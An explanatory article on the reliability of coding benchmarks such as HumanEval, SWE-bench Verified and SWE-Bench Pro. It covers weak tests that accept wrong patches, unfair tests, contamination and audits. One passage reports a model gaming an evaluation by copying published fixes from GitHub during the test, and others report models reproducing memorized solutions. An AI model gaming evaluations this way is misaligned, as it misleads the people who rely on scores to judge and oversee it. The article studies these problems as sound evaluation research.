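GPT-5.1 rated "expected behaviour" by reading the code, and nobody ran it, so the ratings don't show that developers care less than judges about whether code works. In one example, a function has to count, for each day, how many days in a row a share price has stayed at or below that day's price. The developer chose the version that sets the first day's answer explicitly. Five of eight judges preferred a loop that treats all days alike, and GPT-5.1 marked the developer's choice down for straying from the minimal pattern. The first day is an edge case, so preferring code that spells it out doesn't suggest indifference to correctness.

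The gaps for individual judges and properties are also uncertain. Thirteen judges and thirty properties make 390 comparisons, of which about 20 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and Mittal and colleagues found 35. The results pooled over all judges are more reliable, and they show significant gaps for 8 of the 30 properties. In completions and edits, the property that covers error handling showed no detectable gap for any judge. That could mean that developers and judges both give it a lot of weight, or that both give it little.

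In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tried to keep correctness out of the comparison by building 2,944 pairs of Python programs meant to solve the same problem equally well. The programs in each pair differed mainly in one of four ways: the number of comments, how finely the code was split into functions, time and memory use, or readability. Three programmers from a pool of 73 rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B).

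The experts disagreed with one another by 1.74 points on average, compared with the 1.94 expected if they had chosen scores at random. They agreed most on readability, with an average difference of 1.49. They agreed least on comments, where the difference was 1.93, about the same as chance, so taste in comments seems to be almost entirely personal.

The models' own choices were also inconsistent. When the order of the programs was swapped, GPT-5 mini chose the same program only 63% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 35%, while Qwen3-8B always chose the program in the same position. GPT-5 mini's choice between options described in words matched its later choice between the actual programs just 25% of the time. It might, for example, choose "extensive commenting" and then the program with few comments.

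GPT-5 mini also came closest to the experts' overall spread of ratings, but on individual pairs it was 1.85 points away from the experts' average. A model judge can therefore resemble experts overall and still misjudge particular programs. In a small sample of disagreements about speed, GPT-5 mini sometimes favoured the program that was faster on average, while the experts had considered the worst case.

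### Telling taste from missed bugs

When developers' votes disagree with test results, the voters may be rewarding readability and fit, which tests don't measure. In that case, the disagreement is useful information. But they may instead be choosing broken programs because they haven't seen them fail.

The evidence that raters miss bugs is stronger when they judge only whether code works. The student raters in the APPS experiment judged only correctness, so taste is a poor explanation for the incorrect programs they approved. Voters who spend 30 seconds on a page are unlikely to do better. When both programs work, a vote can add information that tests don't, but Mokhova and colleagues' results suggest that much of it is personal taste. Personal taste mostly cancels out over thousands of votes, so a lasting difference between the two rankings would have to come from preferences that most voters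 share or bugs that most voters miss.

An experiment could separate voters who missed a bug from voters who cared more about other qualities. Researchers would run thorough edge-case tests on pairs of programs that people have already voted on. If both programs pass, a preference that many voters share must concern something outside the tests. If only one passes and a voter chose the other, the researchers would show the voter an input that makes the chosen program fail, then ask again. Voters who switch had missed the bug, while those who don't have decided that the program's other qualities matter more. That may be reasonable for a birthday invitation but less so for a payroll system. Project maintainers might decide differently from visitors to a website, because they have to keep working with the code.

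None of the four studies included this experiment. Zhuo and colleagues have published their conversations and votes, so other researchers could run the first half of it without collecting new votes.

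## Wrong programs that pass: HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified

To show that a test-based benchmark has accepted a wrong program, someone only has to write a new test that this program fails and that every correct program would pass. Votes leave more room for argument, because it can be hard to tell whether a voter who preferred a buggy program missed the bug or didn't mind it.

Several groups have done this since 2023, and all of them found false acceptances. On tasks like those in SWE-bench, they found that between 8% and 26% of passing programs were wrong. The figures differ partly because the groups used different models and tasks. The rest of the difference comes from the last condition, because in real software it is often unclear which programs count as correct.

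### More inputs for HumanEval

HumanEval is a collection of 164 short Python exercises that OpenAI published in 2021. Each exercise describes a function, and a few tests check the function that the model writes. To find out how much those tests missed, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built a tool called EvalPlus. It works in three steps:

1. A language model proposes inputs for each exercise. A program then makes many more by changing them slightly, for example by removing or repeating an item in a list.
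2. A written condition for each exercise filters out inputs that the exercise doesn't allow.
3. A correct reference program runs on the remaining inputs, and its outputs become the expected answers.

In the bill-splitting example, changing 100 cents to 101 would have exposed the lost cent. Comparing outputs with a reference program can also fail a correct program, for example when the task doesn't specify who pays the extra cent, but HumanEval's descriptions usually allow only one correct output.

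The new version, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests. The usual score is pass@k, the share of exercises that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, across 26 models, the largest drops in score on the new version were between 19% and 29% of the original score, depending on *k*, and that some models changed rank. With a drop of that size, a score of 70% would fall to between 50% and 57%.

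Most of the added tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues also made a version 47 times smaller than HumanEval+ that catches wrong programs about as well, with fewer than twice as many tests as the original HumanEval. So the choice of inputs matters more than their number, although the researchers needed the large set to find the useful inputs.

### What the reviewers of SWE-bench Verified checked

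HumanEval is now mostly of historical interest. SWE-bench Verified is more recent, and its name suggests that its tests have been checked. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently rated the severity of each task's problems from 0 to 3, and OpenAI removed any task that received a 2 or 3 from any of them. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose the final 500 from the roughly 540 that remained, keeping as many of the harder ones as possible.

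The benchmark's website, SWE-bench, describes this as a check that "the test patches are correct", but the form the developers filled in was narrower. The section on tests in OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* is headed "False Negatives" and has developers judge whether "all reasonable solutions to the issue should pass the tests". None of the questions covers whether wrong solutions would fail.

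A developer who noticed that a test was too easy to pass could still report it under a general question about other major issues. OpenAI's announcement gives easily gamed tests as an example of such an issue, but the instructions don't. The worst score for tests also covers those that are "too narrow/broad", which some developers may have taken to include weak tests, but all the guidance around it is about tests that reject good solutions.

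A test can score well on this question by checking almost nothing, and an empty test, which every program passes, would deserve the best possible score. One task that OpenAI presents as a good example concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra, which crashed when reading the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The new test checks only that expression, and a developer gave it the best score because it matches the example in the request. A program that read this expression correctly but misread similar ones would pass the new test, though SymPy's older tests might catch the error.

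The review reduced the false rejection rate *b* in the score formula but largely ignored the false acceptance rate *a*. OpenAI prioritized false rejections because it used SWE-bench to track whether models were gaining risky levels of autonomy, and it worried about tests that made models look weaker than they were. Its own audit in 2026 found that the review had missed some of those tests. Companies and customers also used the same 500 tasks to decide which model writes the best code, and false acceptances matter just as much for that decision.

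### Running the tests that the grader skips

The easiest way to look for false acceptances is to run tests the project already has. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took the 877 passing patches that three agents had produced for SWE-bench Verified and ran all of each project's test files on them, instead of only those that the pull request had edited. They counted a failure only if the gold patch passed the same test, repeated such tests 20 times to exclude any that fail at random, and ignored tests of coding style.

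Sixty-eight of the patches (7.8%) had broken something, and the agents' scores fell by 4.5 percentage points on average.

| Agent | Official score | Score with all developer tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% |

One of CodeStory's patches changed how Django encodes session data, the information a website stores about a visitor from page to page. The patch passed the official tests but failed a test in another file, apparently because Django's existing decoding function could not read the new encoding.

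These patches are almost certainly wrong, because the projects' own developers had already written down the expected behaviour, and the gold patches preserve it. A benchmark could catch all 68 by running for longer.

### Testing two patches against each other

The full set of developer tests still covers only what some developer thought of testing. To go further, Wang and colleagues used *differential testing*, which means running two versions of a program on the same input and comparing the results. Here one version contains the gold patch and the other contains the agent's patch. If the gold patch is right and the agent's patch is wrong, there must be some input on which they differ. Their tool, PatchDiff, searches for one as follows:

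1. It skips any patch that is identical to the gold patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests and records which functions lead to the changed code. It picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly, starting with those closest to the change.
3. It gives GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, both patches and the code around each chosen function. The model has ten attempts at writing a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
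4. If a test fails with both patches, the model gets two chances to repair it so that it passes with the gold patch.
5. It runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch, and keeps the test only if it always passes with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

Another SymPy task shows what such a test can find. SymPy does not allow a point in the plane to have an imaginary coordinate. A user reported that it also rejected the point (1, 2) when a setting called `evaluate` was off. The check used a function called `im`, which gives the imaginary part of a number. With `evaluate` off, SymPy left `im(1)` as an expression instead of computing its value, zero, and Python treated that expression as true. The check therefore treated every coordinate as imaginary.

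The gold patch changes the condition so that SymPy raises the error only if it can determine that the imaginary part isn't zero. CodeStory's patch skips the whole check when `evaluate` is off, which removes the user's error and passes the official tests. PatchDiff's test tries to create a point with the coordinates *i* and 1 while `evaluate` is off. With the gold patch, SymPy raises an error, as it should, but with CodeStory's patch it creates the point. SymPy also rejected that point before anyone changed the code, so CodeStory's patch broke a check that had worked.

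PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The full set of developer tests had missed 215 of these. Wang and colleagues then compared each patch in a sample of 77 with the request, the tests and the codebase. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

Half of the 22 wrong patches solved the reported problem but broke something else, as in the SymPy case. Six solved it for only some inputs. Three included an unrelated change, such as an accidentally repeated line that created duplicate entries. The last two had coding errors in code that the official tests never ran.

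In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference came from a change the agent made that isn't in the gold patch, while in only 4 it came from a change the agent left out. Thirteen of those 21 patches added explicit handling for some further situation, as a careful programmer might do for edge cases. But extra changes also caused 8 of the 22 wrong patches, so attention to edge cases can itself introduce bugs that the tests don't catch.

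If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 differing patches are wrong. Another 23 failed the developer tests even though PatchDiff found no difference. Together they make up about 11% of all passing patches and raise the agents' scores by about 6.4 points. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports a similar rate from 2024, when Aleithan and colleagues checked 251 patches from one GPT-4 agent by hand and judged 12.75% to be wrong despite passing. The 11% estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong. If all of them were wrong, it would rise to about 31%.

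### Generated tests and the leaderboard

PatchDiff generates tests for one patch at a time. Benchmark operators would get more use out of tests they can add permanently and run on every later submission. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to generate such tests. The model first locates where a new test belongs, narrowing from file to function to line, and then writes it. If the gold patch and an agent's patch give different results on the new tests, two of the researchers review the case and decide whether the original tests were too weak.

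In one task, a function in the charting library seaborn has to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test deletes whole rows, so both coordinates of a point are always missing together. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes the missing *x* values and the missing *y* values separately, and raises an error if the two remaining lists differ in length. The patch passes the original test but fails when a single point lacks only its *x*. It would probably do worse if one point lacked its *x* and another lacked its *y*, because the lists would then have equal lengths and the program would fit a curve through wrongly paired numbers without raising an error.

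Yu, Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on the December 2024 leaderboards of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier tasks. They found 169 wrongly accepted patches in Verified and 176 in Lite. Some of these had passed because of a grading error rather than weak tests. When a test's entry in the results log ran over two lines, SWE-bench's grader sometimes recorded a line of description as the test's name. Correcting this changed the verdict on 79 patches in Verified and 64 in Lite.

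The researchers found weak tests in 5.2% of Verified's tasks and 7.7% of Lite's. The 2024 review could have made Verified's tests weaker on average, since strict tests are more likely to reject an unusual but correct program. Verified's lower rate gives no sign that this happened, but some weak tests remained after the review.

Scores moved very little, but 11 of the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of the 44 on the Lite leaderboard changed rank. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, only four tasks ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%. After the corrections, both had 53.6%.

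Later work with a stronger model found many more wrong patches that had passed. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write tests for untested code near each change. They then had it write deliberately wrong patches that pass, and more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches collected from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, while the tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105.

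The leading agent, ByteDance's TRAE with the Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. An agent using Gemini 3 Pro Preview moved from second to first with 65.4%, and one using Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from eighth to second. All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores all lay within 8.4 points of each other, so small differences in score could change the order.

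A harder benchmark isn't necessarily better tested. Yu, Cao and colleagues repeated the work on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent scored only 45.9%. The agents lost an average of 16.5 points there, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

They also tested 29 models with the same minimal agent, so that the results depend only on the model. The ranking of these models hardly changed, and none moved more than three places. The table shows five of them, all since replaced. The last column gives the false acceptance rate *a* of the original tests, calculated from the two scores by assuming that the new tests are always right.

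| Model | Original score | Score with new tests | Passing patches rejected | Implied *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 48.6% | 25% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 40.8% | 24% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 9.0% | 6.6% | 27% | 3% |

In the table, Claude 4.5 Opus lost 16.4 points and Qwen2.5-Coder only 2.4. If *a* were the same for every model, the opposite would happen, because weak tests would inflate the scores of weak models most. The natural explanation is that a strong model's wrong patches are mostly nearly correct, so it takes a careful test to catch them, while a weak model's patches usually fail outright. Weak tests would then matter more as models improve. But some of this pattern would appear even if the new tests rejected passing patches at random, because a strong model has more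 passing patches to lose.

### When a different patch is a wrong patch

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that adding tests can lower the score of a fixed set of patches but never raise it. TRAE's fall to 62.2% therefore shows that the new tests are stricter, but not that they are right. Most of these methods use the gold patch to decide what the right answer is, so they may reject an agent's patch that differs from it but still does everything the request asked for.

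Wu and colleagues cite two older studies which show that this risk is real and that even human judgments of patches aren't a firm standard. In one, generated tests contradicted 16 Java patches that people had labelled as correct. Ten of those labels turned out to be wrong, and the tests had raised false alarms on the other six. In the other study, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

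The SWE-bench studies dealt with the problem in different ways. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same kind of tasks in a training experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, had an unusually strict rule for counting a patch as wrong.

| Study | What made a patch suspect | How the researchers confirmed the error | Share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, developer tests | Failing a developer test that the gold patch passes | Repeated the test; excluded style tests | 7.8% |
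| Wang and colleagues, PatchDiff | Behaving differently from the gold patch | Examined a sample of 77 by hand | About 11% (estimate) |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | Behaving differently from the gold patch on a new test | Two researchers reviewed each discrepancy | No overall share given |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | Failing a new test | Inspected and corrected the new tests | 19.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two models judging it wrong without seeing the gold patch | Ran an example that exposes newly broken behaviour | 26.1% of distinct patches |

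Yu, Cao and colleagues had a model rewrite tests that depended on details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. They also produced variants of the gold patch that behave identically, and loosened any test that rejected one. Finally, they inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 tasks whose tests were still too specific, and corrected those tests before calculating the results. The new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%, when they are applied only to the other tasks, which avoids relying on these corrections.

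Yu, Cao and colleagues also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, many of which missed edge cases. They left none of the 100 undecided, whereas Wang and colleagues, who examined patches for the same benchmark, could not decide whether two thirds of theirs were wrong. The samples differ, since the rejected patches had failed a corrected test, while those Wang and colleagues examined had merely behaved differently. Even so, the contrast suggests that Yu, Cao and colleagues needed less evidence to call a patch wrong.

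Their main example is open to the same doubt. The request is for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. That program's settings must be text, so the gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five of the agents' patches don't, and they fail if the password is stored as a number. The original test tries only the password "secret". A robust program would handle this edge case, but the request doesn't mention numeric passwords, and a developer could reasonably reply that passwords should be text in the first place.

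Zhang and colleagues count a patch as wrong only if they can run an example on which the original code and the gold patch give the same result and the agent's patch gives a different one. The agent therefore isn't penalized for failing to match behavior that the gold patch introduced. CodeStory's SymPy patch is wrong by this rule, because SymPy rejected imaginary coordinates both before and after the gold patch. However, the rule misses every patch that only partly fixes the reported problem, because the original code also fails on the cases left unfixed.

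The earlier finding that 26.1% of the distinct passing patches were wrong already rests on this strict rule, and another 37.3% remained undecided. Even so, the 26.1% is probably somewhat too high. Two of the researchers examined 15 of the patches classified as wrong, without knowing the verdict, and one judged 10 of them wrong and the other 12. Applying those proportions to the whole set would give 17 to 21%, though 15 patches are a small sample for such a correction. The patches also came from a model with nine billion parameters, and because researchers counted only distinct patches, a correct patch that the model produced five times counts once.

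Better test-writing models won't necessarily solve this problem. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes a benchmark for generated tests with 619 tasks, each with a pool of correct and incorrect patches. Wu and colleagues report that the best system wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed with the gold patch for 59% of the tasks. Its tests also accepted every correct patch in the pool and rejected every incorrect one for only 9% of the tasks. This standard is demanding, because a system fails the whole task if its tests misjudge one patch. The labels also come from the benchmarks' official tests, so some of the "correct" patches are presumably wrong.

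A test cannot settle whether a patch is correct when the intended behavior is unspecified. One of the 51 patches that Wang and colleagues could not decide about was for a crash in the charting library Matplotlib, which happened when a user tried to save a figure to a file and load it again later. CodeStory's patch stops the crash by discarding the figure's canvas, the object that draws it on the screen, so the loaded figure has none. With the gold patch, the canvas is still available after loading. The user had asked only for the crash to stop. Nobody had asked Matplotlib's maintainers whether a figure without a canvas is good enough, and the answer depends on what they want.

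## Tests that reject good work and answers seen in training

Weak tests like those in HumanEval and SWE-bench raise a model's score, but tests can also lower it by rejecting correct solutions, often because they require a specific choice that the request left open.

In 2026 OpenAI looked for correct solutions that the tests rejected in SWE-bench Verified, and then in SWE-Bench Pro, the harder benchmark it had recommended instead. It found so many that it withdrew its support from both benchmarks. It also found that models had been trained on some of the tasks and solutions. The two problems are connected because a model that has memorized the original solution may make the choice the tests accept.

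### The tasks that o3 kept failing

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that o3, its 2025 reasoning model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

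The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too *narrow*, requiring one particular way of writing the fix. In 26 (18.8%), they were too *wide*, checking for things that weren't in the request. The other 7 had assorted problems.

One narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user wanted pyreverse to read type hints, notes such as `a: str` that give the type of a value. The gold patch adds a helper function, `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name, although the request never mentions it. If a model puts the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`, Python stops with an import error before running any test in the file, and the model fails the task.

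A wide test comes from SymPy, whose function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers *x* that satisfy

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

which means that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` left out the answer 0. It should be there, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 are both divisible by 17. The developer's pull request fixed this along with two other reported problems. The benchmark shows the model only the report about the missing zero but grades it with the tests for all three. Models often added the zero correctly and then failed because they hadn't fixed two bugs that nobody had told them about.

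### Unfair tests and edge cases

If the reviewers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. The true number could be higher because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably.

In June 2025, Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, had estimated that only 5 to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were invalid. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading agents could solve, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Extending the rate to tasks that only one or two of the agents solved raised the estimate to 10%. The higher figure implies about 140 hard tasks, almost the same as OpenAI's 138. So the two estimates differ mainly because Brand and Denain judged 35% of the hard tasks they reviewed to be flawed, while OpenAI judged 59% to be. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing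 PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found a valid patch rejected on just 1 of 27 issues, but 27 issues are too few to decide between the two estimates.

Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as unfair. Brand and Denain, who were looking for an upper bound, counted a task as invalid because the request mentioned a bug with negative hours and the tests also tried negative minutes. A careful developer might well have checked the minutes without being told. Unfair tests and good edge-case tests both check something the request doesn't mention, but a test is fair if a competent developer should have got it right anyway.

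Aggarwal and Hu turned this into a definition. They asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the request, but not the tests or the gold patch, and to judge whether every correct fix those developers might write would pass. A patch that handles only the literal example doesn't count as a correct fix. They flagged a task if both models thought that some reasonable fix would fail. This method flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier human reviewers had judged unfair and 4% of those that seemed fine. In SWE-bench Verified, it flagged 23% of the tasks.

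One flagged task concerns a Django form field for picking a date, which crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. To pass the test, the field must return exactly "0-0-0" for such a year. The request doesn't specify this value, and Django already returns what the user typed for other invalid dates. A patch that does the same here stops the crash but fails the test.

To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the flagged tasks. They then reran 2,186 patches from the 30 best public submissions, using only patches that had failed just the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed. If all the patches that now passed were correct, each submission would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points.

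That is an upper limit, since a looser test also lets wrong patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of them, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Loosening tests to be fair can therefore remove some of the few edge-case checks a task has.

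### What models remember

A model can pass an unfair test by luck or because its training data included the answer. Contamination, the presence of tasks or solutions in training data, is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because the projects are public and half the requests in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible.

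In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the request doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning said that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to Django versions. It also showed knowledge of Django's release notes, which list changes like this one. An equally skilled programmer who had never read those notes would have had to guess the name.

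Suppose two models each write a correct fix for 80% of the 500 tasks. On the 418 tasks without a known flaw, each gets credit for about 334 fixes. On the 82 flawed tasks, each writes about 66 correct fixes. The tests reject all of Model A's fixes, but Model B saw the solutions to half of these tasks in training and uses the details the tests require, so 33 of its fixes pass. Model A scores 67% and Model B 73%, although they are equally good at fixing bugs. The best published score rose by about that much over the previous six months.

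Contamination lowers the false rejection rate *b* in the score formula only for the model that has seen the answers, so the two scores differ.

To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the request, the gold patch and the tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each answer. A model judge rated how much new information the answers revealed, from "none" to "strong". Where the rating was strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in its questions.

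All three models had memorized at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact code change for a Django login bug after seeing a fragment of the request. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash was given only the identification number of the Django task about line breaks in usernames and reproduced both changed lines, which a good programmer would need the bug report to work out.

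The probe doesn't show how much memorization adds to a score. A model might reproduce a patch after a lot of prompting but not recall it while working on the task, or it might remember only one function name. OpenAI says that models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it, but gives no figure.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short exercises. Models did better on the exercises most similar to their training data than on the least similar, with gaps of 32 to 62.5%. Some of that gap may exist because common exercises are also easy.

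Scores have kept rising despite the flawed tasks. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026. A model with that score fails about 22 tasks, so it must pass at least 60 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers called flawed.

### Eight months of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI advised other companies to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects written in Python, Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, and the changes are larger than in Verified. People added lists of requirements and names to the requests, so a model shouldn't have to guess a name like `get_annotation`. OpenAI's probe also found fewer signs of memorization in Pro, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

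The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and published the results in July 2026. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automatic filter read the requests, the tests and the models' attempts, and marked 286 tasks as suspicious. Two groups then examined these 286:

- AI agents with access to each codebase ran tests and studied how models had failed. A researcher read their reports and made the final decision. This route classified 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken.
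- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinion before looking at the filter's analysis. They classified 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation, this time without naming a replacement. Some of the tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had requests that were misleading or left out a requirement. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, in which the request specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

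Some of the broken tasks can raise scores because they have low-coverage tests, which check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%, the largest disagreement between them. Both figures may be too low because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that nearly every attempt passes produces few failures. Nobody gave the 445 tasks that the filter cleared the same close review.

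### How a model can pass a broken task

A model with a pass rate of 80.3% has passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 512 are sound. Even if the model solved every one of those, it must also have passed 75 broken tasks, which account for about 10 points of its score. The minimum depends on whose count of broken tasks is right:

| Source of the count | Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Minimum passes on broken tasks | Points of the score |
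|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and researcher | 200 | 531 | 56 | 7.7 |
| OpenAI's overall estimate | 219 | 512 | 75 | 10.3 |
| Engineers | 249 | 482 | 105 | 14.4 |

Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, since they make tasks too easy. But the engineers' 9.4% is only about 69 tasks. If the model passed all 69, it would still have passed at least 36 tasks that the engineers considered broken mainly for some other reason. By the agents' count, at least 26 passes would remain.

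A model may also guess what the tests require. If the tests accept only one of two sensible choices, a model that picks at random will be right half the time, and models trained on developers' code probably do better. Aggarwal and Hu found a few Verified tasks that at least 90% of the top submissions passed, even though the tests require an arbitrary choice, such as the exact wording of an error message.

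Memorization may also explain high scores. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI said in a footnote to its April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5 that laboratories had seen evidence of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic had added a similar note to its results for Claude Opus 4.7.

Finally, some models looked up the answer during the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model had copied the published fix in 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked its access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of these. The other 114 tasks are worth almost 16 points, which is more than the gap in the table. It isn't known whether the model that scored 80.3% did anything similar.

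An audit by Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, raises the same puzzle. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve ran ten model configurations on 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks in May 2026 and used a model to judge which patches were correct. The benchmark's tests had accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones. With these values for *a* and *b*, a model that never made a mistake would score 76%, yet Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. Thirty tasks may be too few for an accurate estimate, or Mythos 5 may have met the tests' hidden requirements more often than the models Datacurve ran.

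### Scale AI's repairs

Scale AI responded in October 2026 with a revised benchmark. Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. These 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but that figure isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 30%, because for 223 of them the engineers changed only the files that control the grading, often just to limit which tests run. The closest match to OpenAI's complaint is the 141 tasks whose tests required something the request didn't state.

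One of the 141 is from vuls, a program that scans computers for security holes. The request was to list the applications installed on a Mac and, if an application's name can't be read, to use the name of its folder. For a folder called `Sample.app`, the agents reported "Sample.app", as instructed, but the test expected "Sample". No run had passed before the researchers added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending. With that instruction, all five systems they tried solved the task.

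The engineers required each request to state any new behavior that a hidden test checks. They almost never changed the tests. To validate a rewritten request, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or the gold patch had to write a passing solution from the text alone.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9%, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, scored 87.2%. The researchers blocked all internet access except to the model itself, so the systems couldn't look up the fixes, though they may have memorized some.

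These scores are good evidence that current systems can carry out a fully described change in a large codebase, but weaker evidence about how they handle edge cases. The removed tasks included 33 with tests that checked too little, but the engineers wrote almost no new tests for the rest. The remaining tests may still be weak, since stronger tests by Yu, Cao and colleagues lowered agents' scores on the original SWE-Bench Pro. The repairs also make tasks fairer by telling the model about the edge cases in the tests, so the benchmark can't measure whether the model would think of them unprompted. Programmers need that skill in ordinary work because users rarely know which edge cases to mention.

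### Whose models the benchmarks rank

OpenAI's own models compete on the benchmarks it judged. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025) reports that OpenAI had the highest score on SWE-Bench Pro in December 2025, at 56.4%. OpenAI recommended the benchmark two months later. By June 2026, R&D World reported a score of 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, far behind Claude Mythos 5 at 80.3%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation a month later.

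Both decisions suited OpenAI, but they may still have been right. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks, close to the engineers' 34.1%, and Scale AI's own repairs confirm that many tasks had hidden requirements. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had also dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June, before OpenAI's audit appeared, because some models had copied solutions. The Decoder reports that replacing the benchmark raised GPT-5.5's index score from 65 to 76, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. But OpenAI's audits are hard to check. As Ganhotra points out, the company never published its verdicts on individual tasks, so other researchers can't recalculate the scores without the broken tasks.

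Artificial Analysis chose Datacurve's benchmark, DeepSWE, as the replacement. According to Epoch AI, people wrote its 113 tasks from scratch instead of taking them from a project's history, and its tests check only observable behavior. This should reduce contamination and make the tests less narrow. Datacurve's audit found that the tests rejected only 1.1% of correct patches, though the company was auditing its own product.

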